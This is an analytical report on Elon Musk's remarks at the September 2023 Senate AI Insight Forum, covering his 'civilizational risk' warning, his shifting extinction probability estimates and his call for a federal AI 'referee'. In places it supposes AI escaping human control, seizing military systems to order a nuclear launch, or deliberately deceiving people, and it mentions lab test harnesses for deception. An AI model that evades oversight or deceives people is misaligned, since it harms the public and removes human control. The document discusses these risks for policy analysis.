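# Elon Musk at the Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023: civilizational risk and the call for a federal referee

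## The Senate forum of 13 September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Elon Musk attended a closed meeting on AI at the US Senate, the first of nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, organised that year. Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and owner of the social network X, and had announced his own AI company, xAI, two months before. *Elon Musk warns of ‘civilisational risk’ posed by AI* (Sankaran, 2023) reports that as he left, he told reporters AI was a "civilizational risk", a danger to all humans everywhere. He also called the chance that AI kills everyone low but above zero, and said the industry needed a referee, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*.

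When Musk warned the senators about AI, he had recently launched a company to build it, xAI. He had also co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. NBC San Diego reported that on the day he launched xAI that July, he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way".

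### Why Schumer called the meeting

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months companies were hurrying to put similar tools into their products. Schumer responded on 21 June 2023 with his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy aims with no bill attached. Jalonick (2023) reported in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* that Schumer called the growth of AI a "moment of revolution" and admitted that Congress was in many ways starting from scratch.

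In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the guests that the framework uses the word "innovation" in two senses. Transformative innovation means new cures, better schooling and stronger defence. Sustainable innovation means safeguards, the tools and laws that make AI systems accountable, transparent and secure. He argued for legislation on the grounds that voluntary measures are weak and only government can bind every firm. Some companies would adopt safeguards unprompted, but rogue firms and foreign adversaries would not. After the session, he argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that the firms that hold out drag the rest down to their level.

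Congress had a poor record of regulating technology. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that the technology industry had grown for decades with little federal check, and that many lawmakers pointed to their own failure to pass any law on social media. Schumer conceded in his opening remarks that when an issue was this difficult, the natural reaction of either chamber was to leave it to someone else.

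In a floor speech the week before the forum, Schumer counted at least eight Senate committee hearings on AI (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*). He thought hearings alone were too slow a way to learn, and he wanted the forums to give the committees enough knowledge to write bills. His model was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put around $280 billion into American semiconductor manufacturing and research. He told Axios that AI legislation would go the same way, with both parties involved and committees drawing on technical advice from the forums (*CEOs tell senators*, 2023). His Republican co-host, Todd Young, also promised that the committees would stay "in the driver's seat" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders*, 2023).

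Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, said the forum was not designed to produce legislation and that his subcommittee would do that, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*.

### How the meeting worked

Schumer invited 22 guests to the Kennedy Caucus Room, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). About sixty percent were well-known figures from technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Most of the others came from trade unions, civil rights groups and the film industry. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic.

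Well over half the Senate attended, though counts vary slightly. Schumer said on the day that over 60 senators came, and Miller puts the number at more than 65. The next day Schumer said about 70, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI's wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. The forum had morning and afternoon sessions, so senators probably came and went.

Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. Schumer and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, then led a discussion among the guests while the other senators listened; they could not put questions to the executives. Schumer kept the public and the press out. (Memories of the format have already drifted. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, speaking in Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), remembered about five minutes a head, after which "we went away"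 and nothing happened.)

Twenty-two speakers at three minutes each come to a little over an hour, so most of the day was discussion, which left the least public record. Zuckerberg and Altman had written out their opening remarks, and reporters obtained the texts, but Musk spoke without prepared remarks.

### What Musk said inside

Miller notes that the public knows about the session only from official statements, guests' brief comments to the press and leaks. The four main pieces of evidence about Musk vary considerably in quality.

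The best evidence of what Musk said in the session concerns the phrase "civilizational risk". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told NBC News that Musk had used it. She was struck enough to write it down, and later showed the notebook to two reporters. *Elon Musk*, an article on Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's companies, relays the NBC account. There is little reason to doubt that he used the phrase, because Lummis is a named witness who made a note at the time, and Musk used the same words to reporters on his way out. But her two-word note doesn't record the argument he was making. In Teslarati's version, Musk warned of civilizational risk if AI goes unregulated, and that condition may be a journalist's gloss on what Lummis remembered.

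The evidence about the general subject of his remarks is also fairly good. Guests who described the discussion to Jalonick and O'Brien said that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, both raised existential risks. Schumer's statement partly supports their account. He referred to "doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room" but did not say who had mentioned them. The topic did not dominate the discussion. Grisales (2023), reporting for NPR, described Musk's warning alongside other speakers' comments about protecting workers and vulnerable groups, and Raji said that she had tried to draw attention to harms already occurring.

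One unnamed person in the room gave Bloomberg a fuller account. According to *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), Musk said that AI could be a tremendous source of good but also carried risks to civilization. He told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on what he called deeper AI. He was particularly concerned about data centers large enough to be seen from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend now.

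Edgerton prints "double-edged sword" without quotation marks, so the phrase may be the source's summary rather than Musk's own words. Edgerton also takes "deeper AI" as an apparent reference to deep learning, the standard method of training neural networks on data. That reading fits badly, because driving software like Tesla's also relies on deep learning. Musk more likely meant systems far more capable than today's, which would also explain the reference to data centers. His advice about cars, if the source has it right, suited his business interests, since he ran Tesla, which was selling driver-assistance software and promising full autonomy.

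The same anonymous person reported that Musk told the senators about his trip to China and said he had raised the risks of deep AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with senior officials there. Musk had spent three days in the country at the end of May. The South China Morning Post reported that in a public conversation with two members of the House of Representatives that July, he said he had warned China's leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the power of the Communist Party. Because Musk had already told this story in public, the anonymous account of his September remarks is easy to believe. Neither version is evidence of how the Chinese officials took the warning, since both come from Musk.

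Bloomberg's source could also have been one of the guests who talked to Jalonick and O'Brien of the Associated Press, so where the two reports agree, they may be relying on the same person. The leaked reports are good enough to establish what Musk talked about, but too thin to support close reading of his wording. None of them describes him making a specific regulatory proposal to the senators. He made his remarks about a referee to reporters outside.

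### The show of hands

Schumer emphasized the result of a show of hands. He asked the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and said "every single person raised their hands, even though they had diverse views." Musk also called the response a good sign, but told reporters, "I believe almost everyone did."

It is unclear from the public record whether Schumer or Musk was right. Schumer had asked the question, so he had the most reason to look around the table. He also had the most to gain from a unanimous answer, which he presented as a message that Congress had to act. Musk hedged his account and had no obvious motive to invent a holdout. He may simply have been unable to see everyone.

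The difference matters less than it might, because guests with very different views could all answer yes. A guest who wanted a new federal agency could raise a hand, and so could one who wanted to leave AI to existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. Arvind Krishna of IBM, who opposed licensing, could raise his hand alongside executives who favoured it. Keeping a hand down would have meant telling some sixty legislators that government had no role to play. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and Blumenthal's partner on a licensing bill, complained to Communications Daily that executives support regulation as a concept but balk at specific proposals, a distinction the show of hands could not have revealed.

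Schumer told reporters that guests had mentioned licensing, testing and other methods, "but no consensus emerged yet," according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). According to Miller, no company made a voluntary commitment at the meeting or was asked for one. The most concrete number was a proposed $32 billion for research that would maximise AI's benefits. Rumman Chowdhury, a guest from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, attributed the proposal to Schmidt.

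Elections emerged as the most likely place to start. Senators discussed watermarking AI-generated images and text, so that others can identify them, as a defence against fake political advertisements. At a news conference the following day, Schumer said that one universal AI policy was probably impractical and that election rules might have to come first. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, left convinced that the country needed a new independent agency for AI and social media. Rounds relayed a much milder idea from the session, a body of experts to advise existing agencies and committees.

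The senators also disagreed on timing. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought legislation was possible within a year, while Rounds warned that Congress was not ready to legislate. Musk, who later met privately with the House Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, agreed with Rounds and told reporters "not yet".

### The dispute over closed doors

Hawley stayed away, calling the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech." He asked why senators would invite the industry's biggest monopolists to advise Congress and then shut the public out, and he wanted the executives to testify in open hearings. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but told Axios that senators sat and asked no questions, and she could not see why the press had to stay outside (*Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, 2023). John Kennedy, a Louisiana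 Republican, doubted that anyone could learn much from three-minute statements and said he was not confident that the process would lead to meaningful legislation.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the choice of attendees. She put their combined net worth at $550 billion and found it hard to imagine such a group representing the broader public. Raji, who attended, was less critical. She thought the organisers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be", and said the test would be whose views senators acted on.

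Defenders of the closed meeting argued mainly that it let people speak candidly. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said the organisers wanted people to feel comfortable speaking. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democratic chair of the Judiciary Committee, generally preferred open meetings but thought the closed one had been more informal, and he hoped it would lead to open ones. Schumer said that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished", and that senators needed to hear from experts first in such a technical field. In December, Fortune (2023) reported a related defence, that without cameras no senator was angling for a partisan moment on television.

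The argument that closed doors encourage candour has some merit for the senators. Lummis had expected a "nothingburger" and said afterwards that she had learned a lot. The argument is weak for Musk, who repeated his most striking phrase to reporters within hours and had told the China story in public that July. Altman, too, had called for regulation at an open hearing in May. No account of the session records Musk saying anything he would not have said on camera. Because the session was closed, he also avoided questions from Hawley, Warren or Kennedy about exactly what he wanted government to do.

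Schumer told reporters on 13 September that later forums could be open to the public, and he and Rounds said the next day that at least some would probably admit the press. When the last two forums took place on 6 December, Miller's tracker still described the whole series as private.

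## Civilizational risk and a chance that is low but above zero

Musk's most quoted words from 13 September 2023 came as he left the forum, when Hillary Vaughn of Fox Business shouted a question at him, asking whether AI was going to kill us all. He answered, "I hope not." According to Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* (2023), he added that people should think of the future "as a series of probabilities as opposed to certainties". He said there was some chance above zero that AI would kill us, and he thought it was low.

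He then moved from AI to history. He asked reporters to consider "the fragility of human civilization" and said that every civilization rises and falls and has "sort of a lifespan", so people should want theirs to last as long as possible. (Mediaite misheard "rise and fall" as "rising call". The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Asked Point-Blank by Reporter if AI Is Going to Kill* has the passage right.)

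Musk also told reporters that the consequences of getting AI wrong "are severe", according to Fung's CNN report, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*. By civilizational risk, he meant something "potentially risky for all humans everywhere" rather than one group of humans against another, according to Sankaran, who was relaying NBC News.

Vaughn was the one who first spoke of killing everyone. Musk accepted her framing and roughly estimated the chance of it, but in his own words he talked about civilization. He may have done the same in the closed session. The Western Journal, citing the New York Times, reports that one attendee remembered Musk saying, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off."

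### Three events under one warning

Musk and the journalists who quote him blur three different events. Extinction means every human dies. The collapse of civilization means governments, industry and the food supply fail, though many millions of people could survive. The third is AI that "goes bad", a phrase Musk used in 2024, which could cover almost any seriously bad result, including some in which few people die.

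If AI causes extinction, civilization has also collapsed, and if AI causes a collapse, it has gone bad. The chance of extinction therefore can't be higher than the chance of collapse, which can't be higher than the chance that AI goes bad. But you can't work out how likely someone thinks extinction is just from how likely they think AI is to go bad. Someone who gives a 15% chance that AI goes bad might put extinction at 14% or at 0.1%.

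The shorthand p(doom), for a person's probability estimate of an AI catastrophe, is also ambiguous. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

Musk's p(doom) depends heavily on whether loss of control counts as doom. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and compared humans beside future AI to chimpanzees beside humans. He also said the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance". If loss of control counted as doom, his p(doom) would be above one half, but he evidently doesn't count it.

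### The argument from a small chance

Musk never set out his warning as an argument. He gave it to reporters in pieces, and they joined the pieces differently. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) runs two of his sentences together, so that he seems to reason from "some chance" of extinction to the fragility of civilization. In the fuller versions these are separate thoughts. A fair reconstruction would be:

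1. The chance that AI kills everyone is low but not zero.
2. Civilizations are fragile, and all earlier ones have fallen.
3. The loss would be severe.
4. So government should take precautions before the harm occurs.

SiliconANGLE quotes Musk as saying that because the consequences are severe, "we have to be proactive rather than reactive". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk* (2023) reports that he also said a potential danger to the public calls for "some oversight".

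The second premise supports the argument less than it seems to. People survived the fall of past civilizations and built new ones, so history is some evidence that collapse is possible but almost none that extinction is. The premise may still matter indirectly, since an AI accident too small to bring down a sturdy society could bring down a fragile one.

The first and third premises carry the argument, and a calculation of expected deaths shows how. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die in an event multiplied by the chance that it happens. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction gives 8 million expected deaths and a 1% chance gives 80 million. At 10% the figure is 800 million, and at 20% it is 1.6 billion. Even the smallest of these is a very large number, which is why someone can call the chance low and still think the matter urgent. (The calculation leaves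 out everyone who would have been born later. Including them would make the totals far larger.)

But the figures range over a factor of 200, even though all four chances might be called "low" in conversation. They also measure the size of the danger, while a legislator needs to know how much a given law would reduce it. A law that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, for example, would save 8 million expected lives. Musk did not estimate how much oversight would help.

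The multiplication also works only if AI "going bad" means extinction. AI could go bad in a way that kills nobody, so a 10 to 20% chance of it going bad doesn't imply 800 million to 1.6 billion expected deaths.

### Two objections

If a chance above zero were enough to justify action, governments would have to guard against every catastrophe someone could describe, because it's hard to prove that any event has a probability of exactly zero. The same reasoning could also be used against strict AI rules, since there is some chance above zero that they would delay a medicine humanity turns out to need to survive. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the cost.

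Musk's argument needs a probability large enough that people can find evidence for it, and a measure that they have some reason to think will work. "Above zero" supplies neither. A chance of several percent would meet the first requirement, if there were good grounds for believing it. Musk's defenders can reply that he said "low", which is not the same as minute, and that the precaution he asked for was cheap. A regulator that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives, which would justify hiring many inspectors. But nobody could tell whether a regulator had achieved a reduction that small or had slightly raised the risk.

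Comparing AI with other dangers would also help. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has said publicly that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If LeCun is right, the same reasoning would justify spending on preventing nuclear war first.

The other objection is that senators have limited time, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for present harms, which Deborah Raji had tried to draw attention to. Present harms include software that discriminates against job applicants and companies that train models on writers' work without permission. These harms have identifiable victims now, and lawmakers can check whether a remedy works.

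The news coverage partly supports this. Fung opens with Musk's remark that AI might kill us all and gets to civil society groups' worries about discrimination much later. The session is weaker evidence, since existential risk did not dominate the discussion.

One reply is that the two concerns can support the same rules. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wanted to protect people at the start and "not try to fix it after they've been harmed". That is Musk's precautionary principle applied to discrimination. Testing before release could address both concerns. But a law that covers only the most capable models would do nothing about a small, badly trained hiring program, and an agency with a fixed budget would still have to choose which concern to put first.

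### Why nobody can score it

Forecasters can test a prediction if it names an event, a deadline and a probability. A common test is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001.

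In his 2023 statement, Musk named an event but gave no deadline or probability. The statement would be consistent with humanity still being here in 2100 and with AI killing everyone next year. It rules out only the views that the chance is exactly zero and that catastrophe is likely.

A number and a date would not entirely fix this. People can score a forecast of extinction only if they survive, and then the lowest estimate always scores best, even if the true risk was 20% and they were lucky. With ordinary forecasts, they can account for luck by collecting many events that someone called 20% likely and checking whether about a fifth of them happened. They can't do that with extinction. Forecasts of collapse or of AI going bad would be somewhat easier to score if Musk had said what would count as either.

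By contrast, Musk told Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025 that half of all miles driven would probably be autonomous within five years, a prediction anyone can check in 2030.

### His warnings before the forum

Musk's best-known line about AI dates from 2014, when he compared developing it to summoning a demon. TechRadar made it the quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The comparison suggests loss of control, but it includes no probability or description of what the demon would do.

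In a 2026 conversation with Musk, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, recalled him saying on a podcast about ten years earlier that rapid self-improvement in AI terrified him most and that humans would at best be its pet Labradors. He replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures". In 2017 he urged US governors to bring in regulators.

In March 2023, Musk signed the letter asking AI labs to pause. In April, he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that AI was more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design or bad car production because it had the potential for "civilization destruction". He added, "however small one may regard that probability, but it is non-trivial", as quoted in Duffy and Maruf's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*. He also used the interview to announce a rival to ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will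 launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). The Hill's *Musk* quotes him as saying there is "some chance" that AI goes wrong and destroys humanity, but a strong probability that it makes life much better.

Musk had therefore already said nearly everything he told reporters in September. He thought AI would probably turn out well, but saw a small chance of a terrible outcome. "Non-trivial" is perhaps a little stronger than "low but above zero", but the two are compatible.

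### From "low" to 10 to 20%

The numbers came later, and they don't all refer to the same event. Nor did they all come from Musk.

| Date | Setting | Chance or remark | Event | Source of the figure or remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10 to 20% | AI ends humanity | Musk, agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton |
| October 2024 | Riyadh investment summit | 10 to 20% | AI "goes bad" | Musk |
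| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | "Annihilation", perhaps used loosely | Musk |
| March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10 to 20%, in five to ten years | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Musk; Cruz named the event |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "Not zero" | Killer robots wipe out humanity | Musk; the interviewer suggested 10 to 20% |
| September 2026 | Cruz on *The View* | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | Cruz, second-hand |
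| September 2026 | All-In Summit | A joke that we all die someday | AI destroys humanity | Musk |
| December 2026 | Tablet magazine | Not zero | Superintelligence destroys all or nearly all of humanity | Musk |

Musk took his March 2024 figure of 10 to 20% from Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, with whom he said he probably agreed. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, Musk didn't explain how he had arrived at it. Hinton gave the same figure again on CNN in August 2026, but said that anybody who estimates probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner.

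Seven months later in Riyadh, Musk gave the same range for a much broader event. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*, quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be great, but that the chance of it going bad "could be 10% to 20%". If both estimates were careful, nearly all the ways for AI to go bad would have to end in extinction. More likely, he was using one round figure for bad outcomes in general.

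His conversation with Joe Rogan suggests the same thing. Sportskeeda reports that Musk gave an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation", which leaves no room for outcomes in between. Yet he immediately described a bad outcome short of annihilation, in which an all-powerful and oppressive "woke nanny AI" executes people for misgendering someone. The 20% therefore looks like the remainder after the 80%, rather than a separate estimate of the chance of annihilation.

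The Cruz interview is the clearest case of a number for extinction, because Cruz asked specifically about "killer robots annihilating humanity", but sources differ on the wording of Musk's answer. Two transcripts, *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH* and The Singju Post's, have only "likely, maybe 10%" and a time frame of ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* has "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years. The Spectator's version is probably right, because "likely, maybe 10%" makes little sense as an answer and Musk went on to call the glass 80 to 90% full, which leaves 10 to 20% empty.

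By July 2026 interviewers were quoting Musk's 10 to 20% figure back to him. Minton Beddoes asked whether he had changed his view since the Cruz podcast, and he replied, "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots. It's not zero." When she asked directly whether he still held to the figure, he said that in the long run we're all dead and talked about the heat death of the universe. She asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. He said yes, with the proviso that "you can't do anything about it".

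He neither repeated nor rejected the figure, but others soon attributed it to him. In its summary of a ten-minute cut of the conversation, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the website CEOInterviews.AI wrote that he "maintained" the 10 to 20% estimate, although only the interviewer says it in the transcript below the summary. Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, presented it as the assessment Musk gave in the interview.

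Cruz repeated the number on the talk show *The View* on 9 September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dates the conversation with Musk to January, but the five-to-ten-year range matches the March 2025 podcast. Cruz was almost certainly retelling an old estimate, so his appearance is not evidence of what Musk believed in September 2026.

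Musk was joking about the subject within days. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he told the audience that he hated to disappoint them but everyone would die one day anyway, according to Haberler's Turkish-language report *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026). But he added that it would be bad if AI seized control of military systems and, for example, ordered a nuclear launch.

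Musk was more careful when he spoke to Tablet on 1 December, and distinguished a setback to civilization from something close to extinction. According to *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观察者网, he said that a global thermonuclear war would set humanity back for a while, whereas an out-of-control superintelligence might destroy all or nearly all of it, and that this possibility was not zero.

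### Does the number contradict "low"?

Few people would call a one in five chance of dying low. Minton Beddoes called 10 to 20% "a high P-doom", and Cruz told *The View* that his reaction had been "Holy crap!!!" A reporter who heard Musk say "low" in 2023 could reasonably have taken it to mean one in a thousand.

Musk, however, talks about these numbers as if they were small. He told Rogan there was "only" a 20% chance of annihilation, and told Cruz to look at how full the glass was. For him, "low" seems to mean well below half. If so, the later figures are consistent with what he said at the Senate and put a number on it. He may instead have raised his estimate in the six months between the forum and the Abundance Summit. "Low" is too vague to settle which explanation is right, but the first seems more likely because in March 2024 he presented the figure as agreement with Hinton, not as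 a change of mind.

His return to "not zero" in 2026 doesn't show that his estimate fell, either, but his view of what to do about the risk clearly did change. He wanted a pause in March 2023 and oversight that September. In 2026 he said he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that his philosophy was "let's enjoy the ride". He played down his signature on the pause letter as one of about 500. He still thought companies could reduce the danger, and proposed that rival labs test each other's models, but he now doubted that anyone should press a stop button if one existed. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", and he was by then building AI models and humanoid robots. Still, his reasoning isn't absurd, since a precaution is only worth taking if it can work, and he had come to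 think that the most drastic one couldn't.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, started from the same premise in August 2026. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, "It's not zero," and added that anything beyond that "is just me guessing". She wasn't dismissing the risk, since she had signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Her answer can't be scored, just as Musk's couldn't in 2023, and it gives a legislator no better idea of how much to spend. But Musk has never explained how he arrived at his 10 to 20%, and the man he took it from calls such numbers gut feeling. The figure reflects how worried Musk was in 2024 and 2025 and is very weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

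## The referee: what Musk wanted a federal regulator to do

To address the risk he described, Musk called for a federal regulator to act as a referee. He told reporters after the forum that it was "important for us to have a referee", because games go better when someone makes sure the players obey the rules and play fairly, according to Fox Business. Dawn's *Musk calls for AI ‘referee’* (2023) quotes him as saying the regulator's purpose would be to ensure that companies act safely and "in the general interest of the public".

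Musk called for a federal referee, but he only predicted that a new agency would be created. In Grabien's transcript of the exchange, he says he doesn't know exactly what will emerge, "perhaps a Department of AI", and that an agency that "stands on its own", similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is "likely at some point". A reporter asked, "You think so?" and he answered, "I think so." Saying that he demanded a federal AI agency that day would slightly overstate his remarks, although he had asked for one in earlier years.

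His view that Congress was "not yet" ready was a judgement about timing, and he explained it by describing the order in which he expected things to happen:

1. A group forms to gain insight into the technology.
2. Someone proposes rules. (He didn't say who.)
3. Industry objects.
4. The parties reach "sort of a consensus".
5. The rules become law or regulation.

The first step describes the AI Insight Forums. The rest doesn't match how American regulation normally works. Congress first passes a law giving an agency the power to make rules. The agency then publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version. It has to consider industry's objections, but it doesn't need industry's agreement. Musk left out the law and added a need for consensus. Taken literally, his sequence would let companies block any rule by refusing to agree to it. He was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't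 mean to give them a veto, but he didn't say what should happen if they kept objecting.

### What kind of referee

A sports referee only enforces rules that the league has written. In 2023 the United States had no federal rulebook for frontier models, so an AI referee would have had nothing to enforce until someone wrote one. The agencies Musk named do much more than a referee, and they differ from each other.

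| Body | What it does | When it acts | Support in Musk's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports referee | Enforces rules that others wrote | During play | Players should "obey the rules, play fairly" |
| FAA | Writes safety rules and certifies aircraft designs | Before aircraft enter service, and afterwards | He named it, and wanted companies to act safely |
| FCC | Allots radio spectrum and licenses broadcasters | Before transmission | He named it, but said nothing about sharing out a scarce resource |
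| Licensing body | Grants or refuses permission to build or release a system | Before development or release | None on 13 September |

The FAA comparison fits Musk's worry best. If a model could kill everyone, a regulator would want to examine it before release, just as the FAA examines an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. But certification depends on knowing what to test. Engineers know how wings fail and how much load they must bear, while in 2023 there was no agreed test that could show an AI model was safe. The FCC comparison is weaker. The FCC allots spectrum because radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out, and AI models don't interfere with each other in that way.

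These bodies also differ in how far they "stand on their own." The FCC is a separate commission, the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, and a Department of AI would presumably have a cabinet secretary who answers to the president. Musk was most likely using familiar names without a particular design in mind.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had just published a framework for an AI law with an independent oversight body. The body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue them. Unlike the framework, Musk did not address which systems should trigger oversight, what powers the regulator should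 have or how companies should be held accountable for breaking the rules.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wanted government to regulate risky uses of AI and to hold companies liable for harm, but he opposed licences. A licence is expensive to get, so it favours large companies with lawyers over newcomers and open-source developers. But a use-based rule applies only once someone puts a model to a regulated use, and a sufficiently dangerous model might do damage before then. Musk's warning about extinction supports oversight at that earlier stage, but his request for a referee is compatible with either licensing or use-based rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had been more specific the day before, when he told a Senate subcommittee to require "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, as Dawn reported.

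### The same idea from 2017 to 2024

Musk had been making this case for six years. In July 2017 he told the National Governors Association that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to be proactive, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. He wanted a regulatory agency to learn what was going on in the field before writing rules.

Musk was using the word "referee" before the forum. In *Elon Musk: Regulation of AI Safety*, a transcript that most likely comes from his November 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he calls for a government agency to oversee "anything related to AI" and confirm that it poses no risk to public safety. He compares this agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The FDA approves medicines before they are sold. NHTSA sets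 safety standards, but carmakers certify their own cars and sell them without its prior approval, and it can order a recall if a problem emerges. An AI regulator modelled on the FDA could therefore stop a release, while one modelled on NHTSA would mostly act afterwards.

In the same interview he gave his best argument for moving early, which was that regulators usually act years after a disaster and a public outcry. His example was seat belts. He said people knew for a decade or more that belts would save many lives, and the car industry fought the requirement "tooth and nail". He also warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the government body meant to oversee it. Both points count against the sequence he gave in 2023. If regulators had waited for a consensus with carmakers, the seat belt rule would have come even later.

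Seven weeks after the forum, Musk repeated the idea in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at the end of the UK's AI Safety Summit. He said regulation "will be annoying", but experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023). In a fuller version of the remarks, he names government as the referee, responsible for ensuring sportsmanlike conduct and public safety (Cointelegraph, 2023). When he spoke to reporters in Washington in September, he had not made clear whether an industry body could fill that role.

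Musk came closest to endorsing specific regulatory powers in August 2024, when he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He called it a tough call that would upset some people. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set threshold. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for violations. It required no licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Musk's support was a single post, but it endorsed specific thresholds and penalties, which his calls for a referee never included.

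### Rival labs as referees

By July 2026 Musk wanted other AI companies to do the first round of checking. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, describes the plan Musk gave The Economist. The leading labs would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before releasing a new model, a lab would give its competitors a week or two to examine it. Government would step in only if someone flagged a problem and the developer was not working to fix it. Musk wanted this to start "immediately", and thought even six months was a long delay given how fast the industry was moving.

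He added detail at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, on 14 September. Each company already has what he called a test harness, a set of tests for whether a model will help build biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. Under his plan, every lab would run its own harness on the other labs' models through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. He said the alternative was "grading your own homework". If a developer ignored a serious finding, competitors could tell the public, and then "the legal liability would be enormous", as The News International's *Elon Musk's bold AI safety idea* (2026) paraphrases him. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies to take part.

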